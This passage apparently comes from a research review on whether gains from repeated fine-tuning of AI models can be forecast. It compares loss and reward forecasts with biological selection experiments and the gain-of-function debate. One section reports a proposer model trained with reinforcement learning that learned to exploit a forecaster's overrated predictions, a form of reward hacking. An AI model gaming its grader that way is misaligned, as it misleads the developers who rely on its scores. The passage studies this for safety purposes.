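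The most likely reason for the higher error is the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Training loss drops at the start of each new epoch because the training examples repeat. In the Open-R1 runs, the visible part of the curve can end before the first drop, so the forecaster has to estimate how large the drops will be. If the settings include several epochs, it can easily predict much more improvement than occurs. This may not be the whole explanation, since the numeric settings alone raised the error only to 0.071.

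Such drops can come from memorising examples, as Evo 2 did, so a forecast of training loss isn't a forecast of skill.

### Noisy rewards and failing runs

Reward in reinforcement learning is closer to a test score than fine-tuning loss is, and it was much harder to predict. Claude Opus 5 had a skill score of 0.43, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.35 and the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison 0.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been among the best on fine-tuning loss, scored −0.15 because it predicted that rewards would keep rising. On a normalised scale, its typical overestimate grew from 0.06 shortly after the visible part of the run to 0.64 at the end. Its 80% intervals contained the actual value 69% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

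That optimism helped in one group of 30 runs in which the reward did keep rising. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model whose forecasts for those runs were not significantly too low. A forecaster's record on runs that levelled off is therefore weak evidence of how well it will forecast a run that keeps improving, which is the case that matters most for misuse.

Zhao and colleagues also used thousands of public logs to train small models to forecast. One with 9 billion parameters reached a skill of 0.71 on fine-tuning loss, as good as the best language model. The same model did worse than the baseline on rewards, and enlarging its training set from 918 to 8,727 runs made it even worse.

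Runs by hobbyists and other members of the public are probably closest to what an outsider with a model's weights would produce. On 211 such runs, mostly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, skill fell to 0.31 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.07 for the curve-fitting program, mostly because the logs were sparse and noisy. These scores may be slightly too high, because some details of the learning-rate schedule shown to the forecasters came from the complete log.

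Zhao and colleagues found no reliable way to predict failures when they compared 100 training runs that eventually failed with 200 similar runs that didn't. With 2% of the training budget left before the failure, the two strongest language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time. When one false alarm was allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures. This matters for repeated fine-tuning because a series of models can look healthy until shortly before it collapses.

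### What earlier runs add

A developer who has trained many models can compare a new run with old ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also given the complete curves of the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726, its error in forecasting loss curves fell by 39%. Curves from three random runs reduced the error by only 3%, so the benefit came from similarity. A keyword search for related runs reduced the error by 42% when the search excluded runs from the same sweep and by 81% when it included them.

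The last figure suggests that developers can forecast much better from their own records than outsiders can. But runs in a sweep usually differ in only a few settings, whereas each round in a lineage starts from a changed model and often uses new data, so earlier rounds are probably less informative than earlier runs in a sweep. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, because they asked for predictions of the rest of a single run, not the outcome of the next one.

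Better forecasts of individual runs also didn't help choose between fine-tuning runs. In one exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every run in a sweep after 20% of training and picked which to continue. On pretraining sweeps, the gap between the final loss of its first choice and the best final loss was at most 1% of the sweep's range. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, its choices were no better than continuing the runs that were already ahead.

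### Later rounds from early ones

The clearest forecast across rounds comes from robotics. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that control a simulated two-armed robot. In each round, the model attempted a task, received a score and a reason for any failure, and revised its approach. The study included 18 tasks, such as stacking blocks and pouring liquid, with up to 17 rounds each.

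Li and colleagues fitted a growth curve to all 17 rounds of GPT-6 Astra's average score. They then used its shape to forecast a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, from that model's first five rounds:

$$\hat q(k)=u+(v-u)\,g\big(\rho\,(k-1)\big),\qquad g(t)=1-e^{-(t/2.18)^{1.30}}$$

Here $\hat q(k)$ is the predicted average score in round $k$, $u$ is the starting score, $v$ is the plateau and $\rho$ is the speed of improvement relative to Astra. The fit used the first five rounds to estimate $u$, $v$ and $\rho$, and penalized large departures from Astra's gain and speed. For rounds 6 to 17, the forecast had a mean error of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming no change after round five gave an error of 0.112.

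The model's weights never changed. Between rounds, the model revised only a workspace containing its own code, tools and notes. Such notes helped in a separate experiment with Astra on six tasks, where success in the later rounds was 15 out of 36 with the full record of earlier attempts and 3 out of 36 without it. The study therefore shows that improvement from retained experience can be predictable, but it can't show whether improvement from fine-tuning is predictable.

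The scoring also made the curve easier to predict. Once a model had solved a task, that task kept a score of 1 for the remaining rounds, even though the model might have failed it on another attempt. In repeated fine-tuning, scores can fall because training on new data can damage old abilities. The formula can't represent a decline either, because Li and colleagues required the plateau to be at least as high as the start, so it couldn't have predicted the fall in the ten-round R-Zero run described earlier.

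The twelve hidden rounds also contained less change to forecast than their number suggests. GPT-6.1 Sol had solved nine tasks by round five, and it solved three more by round eight and no more after that. An accurate forecast therefore needed only one further rise and then a plateau, roughly the shape of the Astra curve.

Other models improved much later. GPT-5.6 Sol solved its only task in round 17, and GPT-6 Sol solved new tasks in rounds 13, 14 and 17. Results from five early rounds would probably have been much less useful for predicting either model's gains. The published error is for one pair of models from the same company, with one series of attempts per task. Li and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

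A broader test suggests that averaging over tasks is important for accurate forecasts. Zhao and colleagues collected progress curves from AI agents that repeatedly revise a solution to a research problem and keep the best score so far. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw a single agent's progress over the first 5% to 20% of its budget, neither forecast later scores better than assuming no change. These curves stay flat for long stretches and then jump, and the two models tended to predict gains that never came.

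After seeing the first 20% of several agents' attempts at the same task, the forecasters predicted the median final score with a skill of about 0.33. Their ranking of tasks by remaining improvement correlated with the actual ranking at about 0.7. A forecast of the typical outcome can therefore be useful to a developer assessing misuse risk, but it can still miss the one attempt that suddenly succeeds.

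### The results of proposed experiments

Some studies collect forecasts before training begins. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters which of two research ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 they fine-tuned on past results and gave a tool for finding papers was right 77% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. On ideas in language processing, the fine-tuned system was right 64.4% of the time and human experts were right 48.9% of the time. On unpublished ideas, whose results it couldn't have seen, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

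By 2026, general-purpose models could make good forecasts about a specific, well-described change. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the part of the run that the forecasters could see. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs that differed in this change, while choosing the run that was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the actual increase was 0.116. All 36 pairs tested the same change, so they count as repeated confirmation of a single prediction.

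In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such forecasts to train a model that proposed changes to the pretraining of small language models. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, predicted how much each change would lower the loss, based on the results of 100 real experiments. The first model was trained with reinforcement learning to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highly. To check the forecasts, Lin and colleagues ran actual experiments with proposals on held-out tasks and counted how often GPT-6 Sol had ranked two proposals correctly. They had not used results from those tasks to train the first model or included them in GPT-6 Sol's records.

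When its records were kept fixed, the forecaster ranked 72% of pairs correctly after 16 training steps but only 37% after 128, which is worse than guessing. The proposing model had learned to produce the kinds of changes that the forecaster overrated. For one family of models, the forecaster predicted that an optimiser change would improve results by 0.7 to 1.25 on a normalised scale, but it worsened them by 1.46. The share of this family's proposals that used the change rose from 30% to 79%.

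Lin and colleagues prevented this by running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the real results to the forecaster's records. Accuracy then stayed between 61% and 69%. On the same proposals at step 96, the forecaster was right 61% of the time with the new records and 46% with the old ones, so the effect wasn't simply due to easier proposals. Adding real results from randomly chosen proposals led to smaller improvements in the models, because random choices often missed the overrated changes.

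This is the same over-optimisation in a forecaster that Gao and colleagues measured in graders. Forecasts used to decide what to train next are likely to become less accurate unless they are continually corrected with new results. Even with corrections, the forecaster got about a third of the comparisons wrong. The held-out tasks covered only pretraining of models with fewer than 500 million parameters, and Lin and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

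### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its panel's median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. Models reached 33%. The two figures may refer to different sets of problems, which could explain part of the 19-point difference.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 FRI study, covers a capability more relevant to misuse. Most of the biology and biosecurity experts surveyed thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. Later testing indicated that o3 had done so in April 2025, within months of the survey. The closest equivalent for cyber is AISI's failed prediction about "Zero Energy".

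All three forecasts were too low, but three cases are too few to show how often experts underestimate progress, and surprising misses attract more attention than accurate forecasts. The misses may also have had different causes. AISI misjudged the rate of improvement, while much of the virology error could be due to forecasters not knowing how capable existing models already were.

These forecasts concern the best result from any developer, not the next model in one lineage. A new record can come from a larger base model, a different company or better tools during testing, so the field can advance while a particular lineage does not improve. A model fine-tuned for one narrow skill may also improve at it faster than the field as a whole. An expert's forecast of the record is therefore a poor guide to how another five rounds of fine-tuning would change one model.

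### Errors by horizon and target

Several of the machine forecasts used "no change" as a baseline, which allows a rough comparison. The last column of the table gives the forecast's error as a percentage of the baseline's, so lower is better and anything above 100% is worse than assuming no change.

| Target | What the forecaster saw | Forecaster | Error compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
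| Average score on robot tasks, rounds 6–17 | Five rounds and a related model's full curve | Fitted growth curve | 17% |
| Fine-tuning loss | First 20% of the run and its context | GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | First 20% of the run and its context | Claude Opus 5 | 57% |
| Median final score of several research agents | First 20% of each agent's curve | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67% |
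| Best score of one research agent | First 5–20% of its curve | GPT-5.6 Sol | 111% |

Averages and smooth losses were easier to predict than noisy rewards or the progress of a single agent. The robot forecast was the most accurate, but it drew on a closely related model, and its percentage comes from one curve, while the other percentages combine many.

Forecasts also improve when the forecaster has seen more of the run. In a separate test on a subset of the loss curves, the two strongest language models had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54 after 10% of training and 0.61 to 0.62 after 20%. The best curve-fitting program was worse than the baseline after 5%, and its skill rose from 0.18 after 10% to 0.48 after 20%. Forecasting from a curve alone is therefore much harder early in a run than after 20% of training.

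Forecast horizons measured in rounds, training steps and years can't be converted into one another. A forecast for the rest of a run usually assumes that the recipe stays the same, whereas Lin and colleagues' forecaster failed because the proposals kept changing. Expert panels have to allow for changes of every kind over months or years. For repeated fine-tuning, the horizon is probably better measured by the number of changes to the data and the selection criterion than by the amount of compute.

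None of these forecasts concerned a misuse-relevant gain over several rounds of fine-tuning. The virology forecast was about a misuse-relevant skill, but across all AI models. The robot forecast covered several rounds in which the weights did not change. The training-run forecasts covered weight changes within a single run and were mostly of loss or reward.

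## What experiments on repeated selection in biology found

Plant and animal breeders have forecast the results of repeated selection for about a century. They choose parents with more of the trait they want, breed from them, measure the offspring and choose again. For one generation, a short formula called the breeder's equation predicts the outcome:

$$R=h^2S$$

The selection differential $S$ is a trait's average among the chosen parents minus its average in the whole population they came from. The response $R$ is the average among their offspring minus that same population average. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the trait's variation that parents pass on to offspring in a way that lets selection change the average. The rest comes from causes such as nutrition, accidents of development and gene combinations that break up when the parents reproduce.

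Suppose the animals in a herd weigh 100 kg on average and the chosen parents average 105 kg, so $S$ is 5 kg. If heritability is 0.4, the expected response is 0.4 × 5 = 2 kg, and the offspring should average 102 kg. If weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 kg, breeding from the heaviest 38% gives an $S$ of 5 kg. Breeding from only the heaviest 10% would raise $S$ to about 8.8 kg and the response to about 3.5 kg.

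The Price equation, a more general formula, separates what selection adds from what inheritance loses. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as:

$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_i(\Delta q_i)\,z_i+\sum_i q_i'\,(\Delta z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait value of parents of type $i$, and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in the population's average. $\Delta q_i$ is the share of offspring descended from type $i$, written $q_i'$, minus that type's share of the original population. $\Delta z_i$ is the average trait value of these offspring minus that of their parents. In the herd, the first sum is +5 because only heavy animals breed, and the second is −3 because the offspring are lighter than their parents.

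This equation holds for any population by definition, and critics have called it a tautology. Frank agrees that it is only a mathematical equivalence but defends it as a way to isolate the effect of selection. He also points out that its general form doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. Doing so requires assumptions about how inheritance and selection will change.

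### Why the forecast weakens

The breeder's equation works over one generation because breeders can estimate heritability from how closely relatives resemble each other in the population they are about to select from. Selection changes that population, so the estimate gradually becomes less accurate.

One reason is that usable variation runs down. A gene variant contributes most to the variation when it makes up half the copies of that gene in the population. At 90% it contributes about a third as much, and at 100% nothing. Small populations also lose variants by chance, which removes $1/(2N_e)$ of the usable variation per generation, where $N_e$ is the effective number of breeding individuals. When $N_e$ is 20, the loss is 2.5%. The table shows the total gain in the herd if the response shrinks at that rate each generation and new mutations add nothing.

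| Generations | Gain if heritability stays constant | Gain if usable variation falls by 2.5% a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 kg | 2 kg |
| 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 50 | 100 | 57 |
| 100 | 200 | 74 |

The two forecasts are close for the first ten generations but differ widely after fifty. Under the second forecast, the total gain can never exceed 80 kg, which is $2N_e$ times the response in the first generation.

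Selection on one trait also changes others, because many genes affect several traits and because neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together. Breeders call these changes correlated responses. Chickens bred for rapid growth, for example, are more prone to leg disorders and heart failure. If each kilogram of inherited weight gain lowers fertility by 0.3 units, a herd that gains 2 kg per generation loses 0.6 units of fertility each generation, or 6 units over ten generations. Eventually the heaviest animals may leave so few offspring that progress stops, even though the herd still contains genes for greater weight.

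The longest-running artificial selection experiment began at the University of Illinois in 1896, when Cyril Hopkins started selecting separate lines of maize for high and low oil and for high and low protein. The original kernels contained a little under 5% oil. After about a hundred generations, the high-oil line had roughly 20%, far outside the original range. The low-oil line came so close to zero that further selection was no longer practical.

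When researchers reversed the direction of selection in part of the maize experiment after 48 generations, oil content moved back, so the lines still had usable genetic variation. Most of a kernel's oil is in the germ, and the high-oil plants developed larger germs and yielded poorly. An early estimate of heritability would have given the correct direction of change for both lines, but it couldn't have shown that the high-oil line would keep responding for a century while the low-oil line reached a physical limit.

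### Gould, Conway Morris and the replay of life

Unlike breeding, in which people choose what to select, evolution in nature has no fixed target. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life could be rewound and run again, the result would be completely different. Many kinds of animal body existed in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and only a few have survived. Orgogozo (2015) explains in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* that Gould saw no obvious superiority in the survivors and compared mass extinctions to lotteries. If the small Cambrian animal *Pikaia* had died out, there might have been no vertebrates.

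Gould's argument rests on contingency, the dependence of later outcomes on chance events and earlier steps. Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, replied that evolution is predictable because unrelated lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions, a pattern called convergence. In *Evolution*, he extends the argument to microbes, noting that bacteria and archaea, two very distantly related groups, independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Orgogozo lists many examples in animals. Light-sensing organs evolved in at least 49 separate lineages, and Australia's marsupials include 13 counterparts of placental mammals elsewhere, among them a wolf and an anteater.

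Convergence is weaker evidence than such lists suggest. Biologists usually notice a resemblance first and look for a shared cause afterwards, so the lists leave out lineages that faced the same conditions and evolved something else. Orgogozo points out that white animals in snowy places look like obvious camouflage, yet the snow flea is dark. Many different species also live together in most places, so one environment evidently allows many solutions.

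The two positions also conflict less than they seem to. Gould mainly asked which lineages survive, and Conway Morris asked which forms evolve. Fast swimmers might be streamlined in every replay even if none of them were fish or dolphins. Orgogozo therefore prefers to ask which features of a replay we could predict. Biologists can't rerun the Cambrian, but they can start many identical populations of microbes and watch them evolve.

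### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same strain and kept them in the same constant environment. The populations have since passed 70,000 generations. His laboratory stores living samples every 500 generations, so researchers can compare descendants with ancestors or restart evolution from an earlier point. They measure fitness by letting two strains compete and dividing one strain's growth rate by the other's.

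Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly in all the populations. Two simple curves describe this slowdown. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give both, using earlier fits to data from the first 50,000 generations:

$$w_{\text{hyperbolic}}=1+\frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431},\qquad w_{\text{power}}=(0.00515\,t+1)^{0.0950}$$

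Here $w$ is average fitness relative to the ancestor and $t$ is the number of generations. The hyperbolic curve levels off at about 1.70, while the power law keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

| Generation | Hyperbolic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

To find out whether the power law or the hyperbolic curve predicts better, Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Over these 20,000 generations, fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbolic curve 1.3%.

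Half of that period overlaps with the data used to fit the curves, so the last 10,000 generations are a stricter test. Fitness rose by 2.7% over those generations, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 3.8%. The power law predicted a 1.7% rise, which is within that interval, while the hyperbolic curve predicted 0.5%, which is below it. In an earlier test, the power law also predicted later fitness well from only the first 20,000 generations, while the hyperbolic curve consistently predicted too little improvement.

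Average fitness across the populations rose more smoothly than fitness in individual populations. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, fitness rose in steps during roughly the first 2,000 generations, as single mutations with large benefits spread. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, gains still ranged from 2.5% in one population to 7.6% in another. Part of this variation reflects differences in mutation rate, which rose sharply in several populations.

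The test also covered only nine of the twelve populations, because Lenski and colleagues left out three that the standard competitions could no longer measure. One of those three had evolved an ability that none of the other populations had, so the test showed only that the forecast worked for populations where nothing so unusual happened.

### A trait that evolved only once

The food supply in Lenski's experiment contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, cells in one population began to grow on it. By generation 33,000, their descendants were using it fully, and the population was several times larger. None of the other eleven populations has evolved this ability.

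Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, treated this as a test of Gould's idea. If the trait required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, strains from every period should be equally likely to evolve it in a replay. If it depended on earlier mutations in that population, later strains should evolve it more often.

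Blount restarted evolution from stored samples in three sets of replays. In every set, cells that could use citrate evolved much more often from later samples than from earlier ones, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from strains of the first 15,000 generations. The ancestor's rate was therefore below about one in 2.8 trillion, with 95% confidence. The trait remained very rare even in replays from later strains, so both history and luck played a part.

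Later work changed the explanation of how history mattered. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, gave strains from different periods the first genetic change needed for growth on citrate. The change raised fitness by about 2% in the strain where it had arisen. It also seemed to raise the original ancestor's fitness by about 1%, though the evidence for this was weak. But it lowered fitness in 11 of 23 other strains, by more than 20% in five of them.

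Leon and colleagues conclude that citrate users could have appeared early but would have lost out to cells with more useful mutations. For a period after that, the first step toward using citrate was harmful in many cells. It could survive long enough for other mutations to improve it only after further mutations had made it useful again and competition had slowed. Someone tracking only average fitness would have had little reason to expect the change in this population rather than another.

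Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute this use of the citrate result as evidence about contingency. Their group had earlier obtained bacteria that use citrate within weeks by selecting for the trait directly. This is compatible with the original result, because direct selection preserves weak early versions of a trait that would be outcompeted under other conditions, so how predictable the trait is depends on what the environment selects for.

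### Yeast over 10,000 generations

Twelve populations of one bacterial strain in one environment aren't enough to show which findings are general. Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) therefore started 270 yeast populations in three environments. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* covers the 205 that survived accidents such as contamination. Of these, 124 had one copy of each chromosome and 81 had two.

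In most of these populations, fitness again rose rapidly in the first few hundred generations and then more slowly. In one environment, however, some populations with two copies of each chromosome improved slowly at first and then much faster. A few other populations jumped to a higher fitness than the rest and stayed there, because a mutation had repaired a defect in the starting strain. The average curve would have been a good forecast for most populations but not for these exceptions.

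Johnson and colleagues sequenced the DNA of 90 populations at six points in time. Mutations accumulated at a roughly steady rate while fitness gains slowed. Populations seldom shared the exact same mutation, but many had mutations in the same genes, far more often than chance would explain.

Other findings from Lenski's experiment did not recur in the yeast. In some of his bacterial populations, separate lineages coexisted for thousands of generations, and six of the twelve populations evolved much higher mutation rates. The yeast showed no lasting coexistence and at most one modest rise in mutation rate. The slowdown in fitness gains therefore seems to be more general than the genetic events behind it.

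### Why fitness repeats when mutations differ

Biologists often explain these patterns with a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible genotype in a given environment. If fitness is height, evolution is a mostly uphill walk. If each mutation's effect on fitness never changed, the landscape would be a smooth slope to a single peak, and mutations could occur in any order. Epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on the organism's other mutations, makes the landscape uneven and can close off some routes. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that without epistasis, later mutations wouldn't depend on earlier ones and contingency would have little meaning.

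Diminishing-returns epistasis, in which a beneficial mutation helps a fit organism less than an unfit one, can make evolution more predictable. Suppose a typical mutation adds 0.10 to a fitness of 1.00, and this benefit halves for every 0.10 the population has already gained. One population's first mutation raises its fitness to 1.10, while another's raises it only to 1.04. The next typical mutation takes them to about 1.15 and 1.12, and the one after that to about 1.19 and 1.16. The gap shrinks from 0.06 to about 0.025, even if the two populations share no mutations.

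The mutations differ between populations because many have similar benefits and chance determines which appear first. If 50 mutations are equally likely to spread first, two populations share the first one 2% of the time. If those 50 lie in five genes, ten in each, their first mutations are in the same gene 20% of the time. Orgogozo describes an experiment in which 115 populations of *E. coli* adapted to heat. Researchers found more than 1,000 mutations, but most seemed to affect two cellular pathways.

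This mechanism explains the data well, but the shape of the fitness curve doesn't prove it. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) analysed 50,000 generations of Lenski's experiment and found that models without any direct interaction between mutations could produce a similar slowdown, for instance if a population used up its best mutations first. Short experiments have the same problem. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* compared several models on 66 yeast strains that had evolved for about 500 generations, and the data ruled out none of them.

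Strains with similar fitness can also differ in other traits. *Replaying the Tape of Life* (Lobkovsky and Koonin, 2012) describes *E. coli* strains that had adapted to glucose through 21 mutations in five gene regions. They did equally well on glucose, but their fitness on other nutrients varied greatly. Like the correlated responses in maize breeding, these side effects depended on which genes had changed.

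### Conditions that make outcomes repeatable

Smaller populations usually wait longer for a rare beneficial mutation. A new mutation that raises fitness by 5% has only about a 10% chance of surviving its first generations, because its few carriers may die by accident. If such a mutation occurs once in 100 million births, a population of a million would wait about 1,000 generations on average for a copy that survives. A population of a billion would get about one per generation. The best mutations therefore appear more reliably in large populations, although several of them may then compete at once.

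The number of useful mutations also affects how repeatable evolution is. In studies reviewed by Lobkovsky and Koonin, bacteria adapted to one antibiotic through mutations in a single gene and its control region, and the order of the mutations was highly repeatable. For two other antibiotics, about a dozen genes could contribute, and the exact mutations recurred much less often. Viruses have small genomes, and separate populations often evolve in very similar ways. Two populations of a bacteria-infecting virus each acquired more than a dozen mutations, half of which were the same, though they appeared in a different order.

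Populations are more likely to evolve in the same way in a stable environment than in a fluctuating one. But evolution can also be predictable when selection changes direction regularly. In *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024) combined 30 years of records from ten wild populations of a stick insect with striped and unstriped forms. In all ten populations, when the striped form became more common one year, it tended to become rarer the next, probably because birds learn to look for whichever form is more common.

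The stick insects already had both forms, so selection only had to change their proportions. Evolution from existing variation is generally more repeatable than evolution that depends on new mutations. Nosil and colleagues found that the origin of new colour patterns over longer periods depended more on which mutations happened to arise.

Starting genotype is the hardest condition to judge. In *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues (2023) took ten bacterial strains that had adapted to heat in one of two genetic ways and let their descendants adapt to cold for 1,000 generations. The two groups started with similar fitness in the cold, but one ended an average of 6.4% fitter than the original ancestor and the other 1.0% fitter. They also adapted through mutations in different sets of genes. By contrast, an earlier yeast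 experiment suggested that a population's current fitness was enough to predict how fast it would improve, whatever mutations it carried.

In other experiments, history affected genes more than traits. *Predictable phenotypic, but not karyotypic, evolution of populations with contrasting initial history* (Simões, Fragata and colleagues, 2017) reports on fruit flies brought from Portugal and the Netherlands into the same laboratory. After about 30 generations, most measured traits had converged, but body size had only partly converged and the arrangement of the chromosomes still differed. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena, 2013) reports a similar pattern in 60 lineages of a plant virus. The lineages' past had a lasting effect on their genomes but was of little use for predicting their later traits.

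Evolution can repeat itself even when later changes depend on earlier ones. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that separate populations of bacteria often acquired the same mutations, many of which were useful only after certain others had occurred. If the first step is predictable, the steps that depend on it can be predictable too.

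### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Whether researchers can foresee an experiment's results has practical consequences in the dispute over gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The dispute became public in 2011, after laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people in flu studies.

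Supporters argued that such experiments provide advance warning. Before this work, scientists disagreed about whether this type of bird flu could ever spread efficiently between mammals. Supporters reasoned that if it can, and if viruses in nature are likely to evolve in similar ways, health agencies can look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines for the most worrying strains.

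Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubted that the experiments predicted the evolution of wild viruses reliably enough to justify the danger. Because of epistasis, a mutation that makes one strain more transmissible may do nothing in another, and a wild virus could become transmissible through mutations that no laboratory has observed. The critics also argued that occasional laboratory accidents were foreseeable.

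In experimental evolution, viruses repeat exact mutations more often than organisms with large genomes do, which supports the case for a watch list of mutations. But traits generally repeat more reliably than the mutations behind them, so such a list is more useful for deciding which strains to study first than for declaring the others safe.

The two sides also disagreed about how well anyone could calculate the risk. In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used past accident records to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, or about 1% to 10% for ten laboratories over ten years. Fouchier replied that average accident rates didn't apply to a laboratory with his safeguards, and his own calculation implied roughly one such event in 33 billion years. No accident record is long enough to test that figure, so it depends almost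 entirely on the assumptions that the safeguards work as expected and fail independently of one another.

US funding rules for some virus research have depended on predicting its results. In October 2014, the government paused funding for projects if researchers or officials could "reasonably" anticipate that the work would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process with a similar test. This kind of rule works well for experiments that aim to enhance a virus but less well when the enhancement is a surprise, because reviewers have to decide before anyone has seen the result.

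## Where the comparison between fine-tuning and biological selection holds and fails

Like reviewers of virus experiments, developers who fine-tune AI models must judge a change before anyone has seen its result. Biologists' findings about repeated selection can help developers only where fine-tuning works like selection. Within a round, a grader selects among a model's outputs. Between rounds, a developer may also select among several finished models. The table shows what the biological terms correspond to in each case.

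| Term | Breeding animals | Selecting outputs | Selecting whole models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One animal | One answer | One trained version |
| Variation | Differences between animals | Different answers to the same question | Differences between versions caused by data, settings or seed |
| Inheritance | Offspring receive their parents' genes | The next model learns to give answers like the accepted ones | The next version starts from a copy of the chosen weights |
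| Selection | The breeder chooses the parents | The grader accepts some answers | The developer keeps the version with the best score |
| Generation | From parents to offspring | One cycle of sampling, selecting and training | One cycle of training several versions and choosing one |

When a grader selects outputs, the mathematics of fine-tuning can exactly match that of biological selection. The earlier rule that multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b$ every round also describes two competing strains of microbe that multiply by $a$ and $b$ in each generation. The breeder's equation also applies to the earlier example, where selection raised the share of right answers from 30% to 66%, a selection differential of 36 points. A model that moved only halfway towards the accepted mix reached 48%, a response of 18 points, which corresponds to a heritability of 0.5. But a developer can raise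 this number by training for longer, whereas a breeder has far less control over heritability.

When a developer selects whole models, luck in testing has the same effect as good nutrition in a herd. Suppose the true scores of different versions have a standard deviation of 4 points, and repeated tests of one version have a standard deviation of 2 points. Real differences then make up 16/(16 + 4), or 80%, of the variance in test scores. The highest-scoring of five versions will score about 5.2 points above the average on the first test, but only about 4.2 points above it on a second. Copying the weights preserves all of that real advantage, though the next round of training may not.

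### Training as development

In organisms, development builds a body from one set of genes, while selection changes which genes are common in a population. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) draws the same distinction for small language models that pass on a text from which the next model learns. Training corresponds to development because it builds a new model from inherited instructions, and selection then acts on the finished models.

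Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, also separates what happens in one model from what happens across many. Dalla Riva proves that a model with the lowest possible prediction error must distinguish any two states of the world that lead to different continuations of some texts in the training data. The theorem describes the target of training, but not whether a run reaches it or how long that takes.

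Selection matters in this theory only when whole models compete. If models pass on their properties, differ from one another and leave different numbers of descendants, the theory predicts that lineages move towards lower prediction error. Selection among models, together with training after pretraining, can also recover distinctions that the original texts supported only weakly. Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small models trained on translations of three books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, so it isn't clear how well the theory describes large models.

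Repeated fine-tuning makes development and inheritance harder to separate than they are in animals. Each round starts from weights that contain everything earlier training changed, whereas an animal doesn't pass on muscle it has gained through exercise. Dalla Riva's theorem assumes that the weights stay fixed across tasks, an assumption that fine-tuning for a particular task violates. Hintze lists copying a model and fine-tuning the copy as one way models could reproduce, but did not test it.

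Passing on the weights from one round to the next can change the outcome. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, traits rarely grew if each round restarted from the original weights. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether each round inherits the previous model's weights or only its outputs.

### Population genetics tested on AI models

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) tested whether the mathematics of inheritance in populations also describes models that learn from each other's outputs or merge their weights. Gilestro, a biologist, directed the study but had AI models write the code and the first draft. Most of the language-model experiments used only three to five random seeds, so independent replication would be valuable.

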